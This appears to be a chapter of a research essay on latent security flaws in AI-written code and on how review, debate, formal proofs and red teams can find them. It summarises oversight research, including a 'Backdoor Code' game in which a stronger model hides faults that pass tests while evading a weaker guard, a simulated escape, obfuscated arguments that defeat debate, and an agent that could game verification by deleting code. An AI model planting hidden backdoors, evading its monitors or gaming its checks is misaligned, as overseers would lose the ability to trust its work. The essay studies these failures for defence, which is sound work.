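Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, come closer to measuring defects. Their census covers more than 180 million repositories. Whenever a human fixed a bug, they checked whether an AI agent had made the previous commit to the same file. If AI commits caused bugs as often as other commits, their share of these previous commits should match their share of all the project's commits. Instead, Claude Code's commits appeared 0.33 times as often as expected, OpenHands's 0.38 times and Aider's 0.56 times.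 Khosravani and Mockus take this as evidence against the idea that AI commits systematically introduce more defects.

Three things could make AI commits look better than they are. The method counts only fixes by humans, so it misses cases where one agent repairs another's mistake, even though these agents spend much of their time fixing bugs. It also checks only one commit back, and a flaw hidden for years will usually have many later commits on top of it. And AI commits are recent, so their bugs have had less time to surface. The researchers compared their shortcut with line-by-line tracing on 357 cases, and the two methods agreed 99% of the time on whether an AI or a human introduced the flaw. But both methods attributed only 1% or 2% of the cases to AI, so they would have agreed almost as often by chance.

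*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. The study compared 2,275 accepted pull requests by agents with 2,275 by humans, all from Python projects, by tracing later bugs back to them. The agents' pull requests were about as likely as the humans' to introduce a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Maintainers had rejected about 23% of the agents' pull requests and roughly 15% of the humans', so the agents' accepted code had passed a somewhat stricter filter.

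The four results are compatible, because agents can leave many untidy patterns in code without causing more bug fixes than people do. The results also don't contradict the benchmarks in the previous section, where most working code failed its security tests, because none of these four studies attacked the code, and only Liu and colleagues measured security.

The studies also ended too early to show much about latent flaws. Rahman and colleagues followed some of the code for only five months. In Alexopoulos and colleagues' data, developers had fixed just a tenth of the security flaws after six months. Even if AI-written code had twice as many security flaws as human code, few of them would have been found in that time. A better study would start from published security fixes, trace each fixed flaw to a human or an AI commit, and repeat this over several years.

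### Does finding flaws use up the supply?

When a program has a limited number of flaws, each fix leaves fewer for attackers to find. If the supply is practically endless, fixing one flaw barely changes an attacker's prospects, and announcing it may do more harm than good because the attacker is unlikely to have found it already. Rescorla made this argument in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), after finding no clear sign that flaws are discovered less often as a program ages.

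Ozment and Schechter challenged that finding in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of the operating system OpenBSD. They separated the flaws already present in the earliest version they examined from those developers added later. Reports of the old flaws did become rarer over the years, though slowly. Both findings can be true, because new code brings new flaws, which can keep the total number of reports level while the old flaws run out.

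Even a clear trend in the number of reports is hard to interpret, because the number also depends on how hard people search. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and researchers find 5% of them in a year, or 50. Some years later only 500 are left, but researchers with better tools find 20% of them in a year, or 100. Reports have doubled even though half as many flaws remain. Reports can also fall because researchers lose interest in a program, and Alexopoulos and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this explains some apparent declines.

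Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of newly fixed flaws rose by about 43 days per year. They thought it more likely that programmers were adding flaws about as fast as they fixed them, or faster, than that they were adding fewer and leaving mostly old ones to find, as one kernel developer had suggested of such a rise. If programmers had been adding fewer flaws, the distribution of ages should have changed shape, but it stayed exponential and only stretched. However, the code containing the flaws was younger than the code around it, and the gap was growing in some projects, including Chromium, so parts of the old code may be running out of flaws.

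AI tools have reopened the question of how long flaws stay hidden. In April 2026, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) repeated a suggestion that discoveries of flaws by AI tools might level off within a few years, as they did for *fuzzers*, programs that feed software huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs in billions of devices.

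The history of fuzzing gives only partial support to this idea. Modern fuzzers came into wide use on open-source software around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the average age of fixed flaws to rise at first, as fuzzers dug up old ones, and then to fall as they caught new ones quickly. They looked for this pattern in the Linux kernel up to 2020, among the memory flaws that fuzzers are best at finding, and saw no difference from other flaws. In the kernel's USB code, fuzzing turned up one batch of flaws in 2017 and another in 2019, and then a different team's fuzzer found more in versions that others had already fuzzed extensively. One fuzzer's discoveries may level off, but a new fuzzer can start them again. (Many flaws that fuzzers catch never receive a CVE, so the study may have missed some of the benefit.)

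At the end of April, Stenberg (2026) proposed a similar test for AI tools. Once the tools have found nearly everything, only newly introduced flaws should be left to report, so the average age of reported flaws should fall towards zero. Stenberg saw no fall in curl's figures and concluded that the project was not close to running out of flaws to find, while noting that one project is weak evidence. The test is also slow to react, because Stenberg's curves show the average and median age of all flaws ever reported in curl, which a few months of new reports can hardly change. And if AI tools find old flaws first, the average age should rise before it falls, so both sides would predict no decline this early.

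Later reports from curl don't show a levelling-off either. In April Stenberg expected close to 50 confirmed vulnerabilities for the whole year, but the project had 81 by late November (*curl on OSS-Scanner*). Many of the recent ones are minor and unlikely to matter in practice, which could mean that the serious flaws are running out first. But in October the project fixed a flaw it rated high severity, its first since 2023 (*All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, 2026).

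Curl also attracts far more searching than most software does, so its flaws could run out long before those of other programs.

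## Can review or proof find the flaw before release?

Review before release can find many latent flaws, but not all. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI models to review code changes that contained real security flaws. The best model found 78% of the flaws, and all eight missed the same 9%. A machine-checked proof can rule out a flaw for every possible input, but someone first has to state the right property to prove.

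Review is difficult because finding a flaw is much harder than confirming one. To find the importer's flaw, a reviewer has to think of a file name that points outside the folder, among everything else that might go wrong. Once somebody has made an archive containing such a name, anyone can run the importer on it and see where the file lands. One bad input is enough to show that a program has a flaw, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every bad input, which no number of harmless examples can do.

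Yang and colleagues used this asymmetry to build their benchmark, SecPRBench. It has 265 flaws from nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL, nearly all of them paired with the change that introduced them. They confirmed most of the pairings by replaying an attack on successive versions of the code, as SecureVibeBench did. Confirmation took expert judgement for 48 flaws where automatic checks were not enough, for example because the flaw depended on timing.

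### AI critics

Researchers first tested AI *critics*, models that point out problems in another model's output, on fairly simple work. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people who saw a model's critique found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who did not. In the same experiments, larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written programs and used the results to train a critic called CriticGPT. It helped people find bugs, but such critics also reported problems that did not exist.

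False alarms matter a great deal in practice, because developers stop reading a tool that raises too many. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI built a code reviewer around this problem. The team wanted the reviewer to make a comment only if its expected value was positive:

$$P\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{check}}-(1-P)\,C_{\text{false alarm}},$$

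where $P$ is the chance that the comment is right and the three costs are the damage it would prevent, the time a person needs to check it and the harm of a false alarm.

This rule can favour reporting even an unlikely latent flaw. Suppose the reviewer is 5% sure of a bug, checking it takes an hour, and a false alarm loses goodwill worth another hour. If the bug would take ten hours to clean up, the comment has an expected value of about −1.5 hours and the reviewer should stay silent. If an attacker could use the bug to do 1,000 hours of damage, the expected value is about +48 hours. But the reviewer has to think of the attack to make the second estimate. If it considers only ordinary use, it will stay silent in both cases.

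For its deployed code reviewer, OpenAI accepted a modest loss of *recall* (the share of real problems that a reviewer finds) for higher *precision* (the share of its reports that are right). During training, where no developer has to read the alarms, the company prefers an over-sensitive checker. By October 2025, the deployed reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

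These figures show that developers find the comments useful, but the figures cover bugs of every kind. The team also measured recall on problems that people had already confirmed, so the test could not count flaws that everyone had missed. When the team reduced the reviewer's thinking budget, recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

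### How AI reviewers miss security flaws

In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) gave three models 40 pull requests that had introduced security flaws into Airbnb's code, without saying whether anything was wrong. Airbnb had learned of the flaws through its bug bounty, hired testers and its own engineers. GPT-5.5 found 52% of the flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32% and Claude Opus 4.7 found 18%. With 40 cases, only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is statistically clear.

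When the models missed a flaw, they usually reported nothing. Their instructions, which Airbnb also uses in its everyday reviews, were to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm. Opus 4.7 approved 12 of the 40 changes without opening any files. Most of these were small edits, such as a changed parameter or a new setting, and Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri note that such edits often introduce access control flaws. All three models found more flaws (37% to 71% of 49) when they had to audit a list of files in the whole codebase, although that task differed in several ways and the list narrowed the search.

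In one case, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both identified the same odd piece of code, which bypassed a permission check. Sonnet 4.6 described it as an unconventional way to write the program. GPT-5.5 also traced what an outsider could do with it and found that anyone could perform a privileged operation on behalf of any user. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri say Sonnet 4.6 lacked an "attacker mindset" here.

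SecPRBench tests newer models on many more cases. Grok 4.6, GPT-6-Sol, GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found between 74% and 78% of the flaws, and the differences among them are not statistically significant. The weakest of the eight models, MiniMax M3, found 32%. Progress has been fast. GPT-6-Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6-Sol missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6-Sol found.

Combining the models helped less than their individual scores suggest. All eight missed the same flaw in 23 of 265 tasks. If their misses had been independent, this would have happened about once in 5,400 tasks. Some flaws are evidently hard for every current model, so an overseer gains little by adding a fifth or sixth reviewer of the same kind. SecPRBench includes only flaws that somebody eventually found and fixed, and those that nobody has found yet may be even harder.

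In 68% of the misses, the model commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. For instance, a nine-line change to curl left a request pointing to memory that the program might already have released. All eight models commented on the right file, but four reported that the program failed to release the memory, nearly the opposite mistake. A developer who trusted such a report might repair something harmless and leave the real flaw in place.

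Tools designed for security review did not solve this problem. OpenAI's Codex Security tool lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's recall by 8.3 percentage points, mainly because it more often reported no findings. Anthropic's Defending Code tool raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points and found six flaws that all eight models had missed, but at about ten times the typical cost. The six reports that identified these flaws each contained more than a dozen findings, which a developer would have to read through. Neither SecPRBench nor the Airbnb study measured how many of the extra findings were false alarms.

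### Knowing that something is wrong, and knowing what

A reviewer who rejects an output for the wrong reason can look as good as one who understands the flaw. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) introduced a benchmark that scores the verdict and the diagnosis separately. Yang and colleagues cite the paper's finding that AI reviewers often block a pull request without identifying what is wrong with it. Blocking the request keeps the flaw out for the moment, but its author still doesn't know what to fix.

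FindTheFlaws tests the same distinction outside security. Recchia and colleagues assembled five datasets covering medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors in each flawed solution. A model had to decide whether a solution was sound and, if not, name the error. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at spotting flawed solutions but much worse at naming the errors.

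People have the same difficulty. In one dataset, human programmers were 92% accurate at judging whether an argument about a program had reached the right verdict, but their account of the argument's error matched the reference annotator's in only 60% of cases. When the argument had reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning, agreement fell to 26%. Some of these disagreements may come from experts describing the same problem differently.

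Most errors in FindTheFlaws lead to a wrong answer, which makes them easier to expose than latent flaws. Its programming set includes a sabotaged program only if ordinary test cases revealed the bug. A good score on this set is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer could find a flaw like the one in the importer, which passes every functional test.

### Debate between models

In *debate*, a method of scalable oversight, models argue in front of a weaker judge so that the judge does not have to find every problem alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a simple version in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model proposes an answer, and a second copy of the model acts as critic and says whether it agrees. Both argue their case, and the weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the proposer argues for its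 answer without a critic.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer could check. The table gives the change in *macro-F1*, a score that weighs right and wrong answers equally, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
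| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers. That error matters most for training because it rewards the model for producing wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said, though five pairings are too few to establish this firmly. The gpt-oss judge often just summarised the critic's opinion. It did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave nearly all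 the benefit with less computation.

Nobody in this experiment argued about security. A program counted as correct if it passed its tests, so a critic who pointed out an exploitable flaw in a program that passed would have counted as wrong.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. In four games, they set a "Guard" against a "Houdini" that tried to defeat it, and rated the models' skill in each role with the Elo system from chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

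$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}},$$

where $E_G$ and $E_H$ are the two ratings. Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. The team then estimated how each role's rating depended on a model's general ability, as measured by people's votes on Chatbot Arena.

One of the games, Backdoor Code, resembles the problem of latent flaws. Houdini adds a hidden fault to a program and wins if the program still passes its tests, fails on an input Houdini has chosen, and does not make the Guard suspicious. For a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight would succeed 10.0% of the time, compared with 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 9.4% in a simulated escape. The estimates allow for intermediate steps in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer.

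The 10% is not an estimate of how well code review works today, because the models are old, the programs were short, and many of the backdoors were obvious to people. Stronger Houdinis also won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better. Accidental flaws differ too, since nobody is trying to hide them. Still, extra ability helped the attacker more than the defender, which is a bad sign for this kind of review.

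### Can a judge settle a dispute about an attack that nobody has built?

In Backdoor Code, Houdini had to supply the input that triggered the fault, so anyone could confirm it by running the program. In SecPRBench, the judge compared each report with a description of the real flaw. An overseer reviewing new code normally has neither a triggering input nor a description of the flaw.

If the critic can build a working attack, the overseer can confirm the flaw by running it, even if the overseer is much weaker than the critic. Often a partial demonstration is enough. A critic might say that the importer checks a file's path before the operating system has resolved it, and the overseer can confirm this by reading two lines of code. SecPRBench likewise gave credit for a sound explanation of how a flaw works, even without a working attack.

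A claim that no attack exists is much harder to judge. The proposer can divide it into smaller claims about each part of the program, and the critic can challenge the part that looks weakest. If the critic finds no flaw, the overseer still can't conclude that none exists. The 23 flaws that eight models missed suggest that a proposer and critic could easily overlook the same flaw.

Debate can also fail when arguments are long. In 2020 Barnes and colleagues described *obfuscated arguments*, in which every step looks plausible and the conclusion is wrong, but neither side can say which step fails. An honest critic may therefore lose the debate despite having good reason to doubt a program's safety. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate that aims to reduce this risk, but their work is theoretical, and the experiments above did not test it.

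An overseer can sometimes act without settling the dispute. Checking each file's final location takes only a few lines of code, so a plausible argument that an attack might exist is reason enough to add the check. The dispute matters more when the suggested repair would take a lot of work or break something that users need.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification proves that no bad inputs exist instead of searching for them. Somebody writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a person or an AI system writes a proof that the program meets it. A program called a *proof checker*, such as Lean or Rocq, then verifies every step. The developers of Lean point out that one proof covers every possible input, whereas a test covers only the examples somebody tried.

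*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what a proof does and does not guarantee. A library reads data from a block of $n$ bytes. When a program asks for $L$ bytes, the library reads the smaller of $L$ and $n$. If $L$ is at most $n$, it reads $L$ bytes, which fit. If $L$ is larger, it reads $n$ bytes, which also fit. These two cases cover every possible request, so the library never reads past the end of the block.

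But the proof assumes that reading starts at the beginning. Programs often read data in pieces, with each read starting where the last one stopped. From position $p$, the library reads up to

$$p+\min(L,n),$$

which can be greater than $n$. With a block of 64 bytes and two requests for 40, the second read ends at byte 80, 16 bytes past the end, and may pick up whatever the computer has stored there. The correct rule is to read the smaller of $L$ and $n-p$ bytes. Then the last position is at most $p+(n-p)=n$, wherever the read starts. The original proof contained no mistake, but its specification covered only programs that read once.

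Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives the example of a function that should add one to a number but subtracts one instead. The function is provably correct if the specification requires only that it take a whole number and return a whole number.

A proof can also fail in practice because it rests on a false assumption about the environment. Programmers once proved that binary search, a standard way to search a sorted list, was correct. The algorithm finds a midpoint by adding two positions and halving the sum. The proofs assumed that whole numbers have no size limit, but many programming languages impose one, and in a very long list the sum can exceed it. A proof could have missed the flaw in Docker's archive library in the same way if it had assumed that the operating system reads a path exactly as the library does.

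### Bugs in verified systems

Studies of verified software have found bugs mostly in the parts the proofs don't cover. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Eleven were in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. One of the shim bugs let a user inject extra commands into a request.

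The team spent more than eight months on the study and specifically looked for errors in the verified protocols, but found none. Comparable unverified systems had many. The proofs therefore seem to have worked, and they also narrowed the search for the remaining bugs. The 16 bugs were in parts totaling only a few hundred lines, and a set of tests aimed at those parts could detect 13 of them.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a similar result for lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified. The investigator removed the proofs and documentation so that the AI agent searching for bugs would not know the code was verified. The agent ran fuzzers about 106 million times and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found that a small malicious archive could crash the part that reads archive files, which had no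 proofs. It also found a memory error in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on.

One of lean-zip's main theorems states that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This is a strong guarantee for ordinary users, but it doesn't cover archives made without lean-zip's own compressor, which an attacker is free to use.

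Errors in proof checking itself are rarer. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one from September. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, and for one text function the compiled code contradicted the function's mathematical definition. The security company used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's core checker was sound, and anyone who listed the proof's assumptions would have seen that the proof also depended on the compiler. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independent versions of the core checker, which protect users against a mistake in any one version but not against overlooking an extra assumption.

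### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, cost was the main obstacle to formal verification. Lim and colleagues note that seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 20 person-years to verify. AI systems have made the proofs far cheaper. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that a system called CryptoProver took 11.4 hours and $466.99 to write the proofs and internal specifications for a cryptographic library already in use. People had supplied the top-level specifications and a set of trusted facts. Such a proof shows that the code carries out a cipher correctly, but not that the cipher resists attack.

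Lim and colleagues describe the largest effort so far, OSS-Verify, by Anthropic and the company Theorem. It covers 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. To avoid writing specifications by hand, it reuses the small programs that developers had written for fuzzing, and an AI agent proves that each one cannot crash on any input under 64 megabytes. The agent also found hundreds of bugs, including some that only very large inputs trigger. It is allowed to repair the library when it finds a bug, but OSS-Verify's developers penalise each change, because the agent could otherwise make the proof easy by removing any code that might crash.

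Lim and colleagues object that each fuzzing program uses a library in only one way, as in their example of a library that reads once. A label such as "verified" could therefore give the library's users false confidence.

The quality of specifications is now a bigger problem than the ability to prove that programs meet them. CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark, asks an AI system to write a specification, a program and a proof for each of 161 short programming problems. In the original tests, the best systems completed one problem. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the exercise with three newer agents, which completed between 75% and 96% of the problems with sound specifications. But 80 of the 161 human-written reference specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings.

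The reference specifications also tended to be too loose. Some did not restrict what a program could do with inputs outside the expected range, which are the inputs an attacker would try. The agents did better than the human reference at this stage, and the strongest one wrote arguably valid specifications for 99% of the problems, although the agents themselves made most of those judgements. These were short exercises with a clear purpose, and real software has many more unwritten requirements.

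Verification of production code usually leaves some parts out. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) covers code in SymCrypt, a widely used cryptographic library. The team marked the boundaries of the verified part in the source code and left the interface with C code outside them. The proofs also depend on a model of how certain processor instructions behave, so the team compared the model with real processors.

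Lim and colleagues want to replace the fuzzing programs with ones that cover every permitted way of using a library. They had AI agents work out the rules from the code and documentation, checked the results by hand and published specifications for 29 libraries. They left the proofs as an open challenge, because each proof must now cover sequences of calls of any length.

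## What does a red team show when it finds little or nothing?

A red team that finds nothing may not have searched long enough. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) describes a hypothetical program with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. A team that spends 1,000 hours on this program should find about one bug, and has a 37% chance of finding none. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, the team has a 99% chance of finding no security flaws, even though the program has 10,000 of them.

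A clean result is worth more when somebody has measured how often the same team finds flaws that are known to be there.

### Anderson's attacker and defender

In Anderson's example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian defends the computer. He has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the benefit of 10 million hours of testing a year. If a bug takes $T$ hours to find on average, the chance of finding it within $t$ hours is

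$$1-e^{-t/T}.$$

For Brian, $t/T$ is 0.01, so after a year he has found about 1% of the million bugs, or 10,000. Paddy has found about one, and the chance that Brian has found the same one is 1%.

The paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would be right if Brian had 100 million hours. This error understates the attacker's advantage. Anderson also writes that Brian will find Paddy's bug after ten years, but the chance that he will have found it by then is only 63% at the published rate and just under 10% at the corrected rate. Paddy will have found about nine more bugs in that time.

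Brian's 1% does not depend on how many bugs the program has, but Paddy's search takes longer when there are fewer. If only 10,000 of the bugs are security flaws, Paddy needs to recruit 100 volunteers or trade information with other attackers to find one in a year. Anderson considered this a small obstacle compared with the effort of an effective defence.

Anderson also suggested two ways to overcome these odds. Developers can sometimes remove a whole class of flaws with a single change, such as a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) that prevents a common memory error everywhere. Or they can make the security-critical part of a system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that commercial developers would do this soon, because it would make applications harder to build.

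### Are all flaws equally hard to find?

The example assumes that every bug takes equally long to find, but Anderson notes that the real statistics are more complicated. Some flaws are much easier to find than others, and two testers are most likely to both find the easier ones.

Suppose Paddy still finds one flaw per 1,000 hours at the start, but on average half of these early finds come from 1,000 easy flaws and half from the remaining 999,000, which are hard. Each easy flaw then takes an average of about 2 million hours to find, and each hard one about 2 billion. In 10 million hours, Brian finds more than 99% of the easy flaws and 0.5% of the hard ones. Paddy's first flaw is equally likely to be easy or hard, so the chance that Brian has already found it is about 50%, compared with 1% in Anderson's version.

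Brian's work is therefore much more useful than it appears from Anderson's figures, but it still doesn't keep Paddy out. If Brian fixes everything he has found before Paddy starts, Paddy needs about 2,000 hours to find a flaw instead of 1,000.

Both versions also assume that the two men search at random. An attacker who knows the defender's methods can look where those methods work badly, which reduces the overlap. If both use the same AI model, the overlap should be larger. In the benchmark of AI code reviewers described in the previous section, all eight models missed the same 23 flaws, which suggests that even different models have much in common.

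### Estimating what the testers missed

Statisticians have several ways to estimate what a search has missed, and each depends on how the search was done. The simplest applies when a tester runs $n$ independent random trials and none of them fails. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the $p$ for which

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If the document importer handles a million random archives without failing, its failure rate on such archives is probably below three in a million. That bound applies only to archives drawn the same way, not to one an attacker has designed.

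Even when the attacker draws attempts from the same distribution as the red team, the bound can be weak. Suppose a red team makes 300 random attempts at one kind of attack and all fail. The success rate could still be as high as 1% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who also made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this attacker's chance is below 5%, the red team would need about 17,500 failures in a row, nearly 60 times the attacker's number of attempts.

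A second method estimates the chance that the next trial will reveal something new. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during their wartime codebreaking. If $f_1$ is the number of results that have appeared exactly once in $n$ trials, the chance is roughly

$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

The chance that the next report describes a new flaw is about the share of existing reports whose flaw appears in no other report, because each of those flaws would be new to someone who had read only the other reports. If testers file 200 reports and 30 flaws appear in only one report each, the next report has about a 15% chance of describing a new flaw. Testers can use this figure to estimate how soon they will find something new by continuing in the same way. They can't use it to estimate how many flaws remain, since a 15% chance could come from a few flaws that are fairly easy to find or thousands that are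 very hard to find.

To estimate the total, an overseer can have two teams search the same version independently. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so its 30 are probably about a quarter of all the flaws:

$$N\approx\frac{40\times30}{10}=120.$$

The teams found 60 different flaws between them, which leaves about 60 still to find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate here is rough because the teams' findings overlap on only 10 flaws, and a standard calculation gives a range of about 70 to 160 flaws in total.

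The estimate is too low if the teams tend to find the same kinds of flaws. Say a program has 50 flaws that both teams know how to look for and 200 that neither would recognise. If the teams find 40 and 30 of the first 50, about 24 will be on both lists, and the formula gives a total of 50 when there are really 250. The estimate is too high if the teams divide the work, with one examining the network code and the other the file handling, because few flaws will be on both lists even if each team finds nearly everything in its own part.

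### Why a longer search may add little

If a search has found no flaws, the last two methods have nothing to count. Marcel Böhme's 2018 paper *STADS* avoids this problem by treating fuzzing as a search for new species. The tester counts every new kind of behaviour, such as a new path through the code, instead of only crashes. An input that exposes a flaw will usually produce new behaviour, so the chance of finding new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of finding a flaw. A fuzzer that has stopped finding new paths probably won't find a crash soon either.

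This reasoning can fail for the importer. A file name that points outside the folder may run the same lines of code as an ordinary name. The fuzzer would then record no new code path, and since nothing crashes, it would record no failure either.

Another problem is that modern fuzzers adapt as they run. They keep inputs that reached new code and make variations on them, so the chance of reaching a particular flaw rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz showed in 2021 that estimators designed for purely random testing can greatly understate the remaining risk when a fuzzer adapts this way. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer. The researchers proposed estimators that correct for the adaptation.

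Finding additional flaws can take far more computing power. In 2020 Böhme and Falk analysed fuzzing campaigns on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines finds the same flaws in about half the time, but finding more flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines. Each additional flaw may require another doubling, so if ten machines find a certain number in a day, finding five more in a day could take 320 machines.

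This pattern arises when each remaining flaw is rarer than the last. If one input in a thousand triggers the first flaw, one in two thousand the second and one in four thousand the third, each doubling of the number of inputs reveals about one more flaw. A red team that doubles its budget and finds only one more flaw may still have many left to find. But an attacker with the same fuzzer also has to double the number of inputs to find each new flaw, so fuzzing still protects against attackers with similar methods and budgets.

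### Planting flaws to test the testers

An overseer can also measure a red team by planting flaws in a program and counting how many the team finds. If the team finds 15 of 20 planted flaws, its hit rate is 75%. If it also finds 12 real flaws, and these are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the program probably had about 16 real flaws, and the team missed about four.

Planted flaws are particularly useful when the team finds no real ones. If the owners plant 20 flaws and the team finds them all, it probably misses fewer than about 14% of flaws of that kind, so its failure to find a real one is good evidence that few or none of that kind exist. A team that misses all 20 has learned almost nothing about the program. The owners have to plant the flaws in a separate copy so that none reaches users.

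The largest test of this kind for AI systems was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered automated systems that searched open-source software for flaws and wrote repairs without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the code, and together the systems found 54 of these and repaired 43. Reports differ on whether 63 or 70 flaws were planted, so the combined hit rate was 86% or 77%, which is higher than any single system's. In the semifinal a year earlier, the combined rate was 37%.

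The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, but they probably found a smaller share of the real flaws than of the planted ones. The organisers knew that each planted flaw could be triggered, and it had been in the code only for the competition. Any real flaws had already survived the maintainers' reviews and tests, which would have removed the easiest ones. Dividing 18 by the hit rate on planted flaws would suggest that the software contained only 21 to 23 real flaws, with three to five still unfound, which is very hard to believe.

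### What a stronger tester found in Firefox

A well-tested program can still contain many undiscovered security bugs. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 in its Firefox web browser, compared with about 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. AI models found most of the 423, even though engineers and outside researchers had already fuzzed, analysed and reviewed the browser for more than two decades.

The first large batch of AI findings came from outside Mozilla. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic used the model Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for two weeks. The model reported a serious memory flaw after 20 minutes. In total, the team scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, 22 of these were security flaws. Some of the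 less serious findings resembled what fuzzers usually catch, but the model also found kinds of logic error that fuzzers had missed.

Mozilla then searched the browser with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. Firefox 150 fixed 271 more flaws, two releases after the version that fixed most of the earlier ones. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that this was over ten times the number Opus 4.6 had found.

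| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Who searched | Anthropic's researchers | Mozilla's engineers |
| Where | JavaScript engine first, then other areas | Files and functions across the browser |
| Release with the fixes | Mostly Firefox 148 | Firefox 150 |
| Security flaws | 22 | 271 |
| Rated high severity | 14 | 180 |

The two searches differed in much more than the model, so the figures don't show that Mythos Preview is ten times better at finding flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that its engineers built their own *harness* after receiving the first reports. A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools, here including a way to write and run tests for suspected flaws. The engineers tuned the harness while watching it work, then ran many copies in parallel, each searching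 one file. They first used the harness with Opus 4.6, which found what Mozilla calls an impressive number of previously unknown flaws. Switching to Mythos Preview was easy once everything else was in place.

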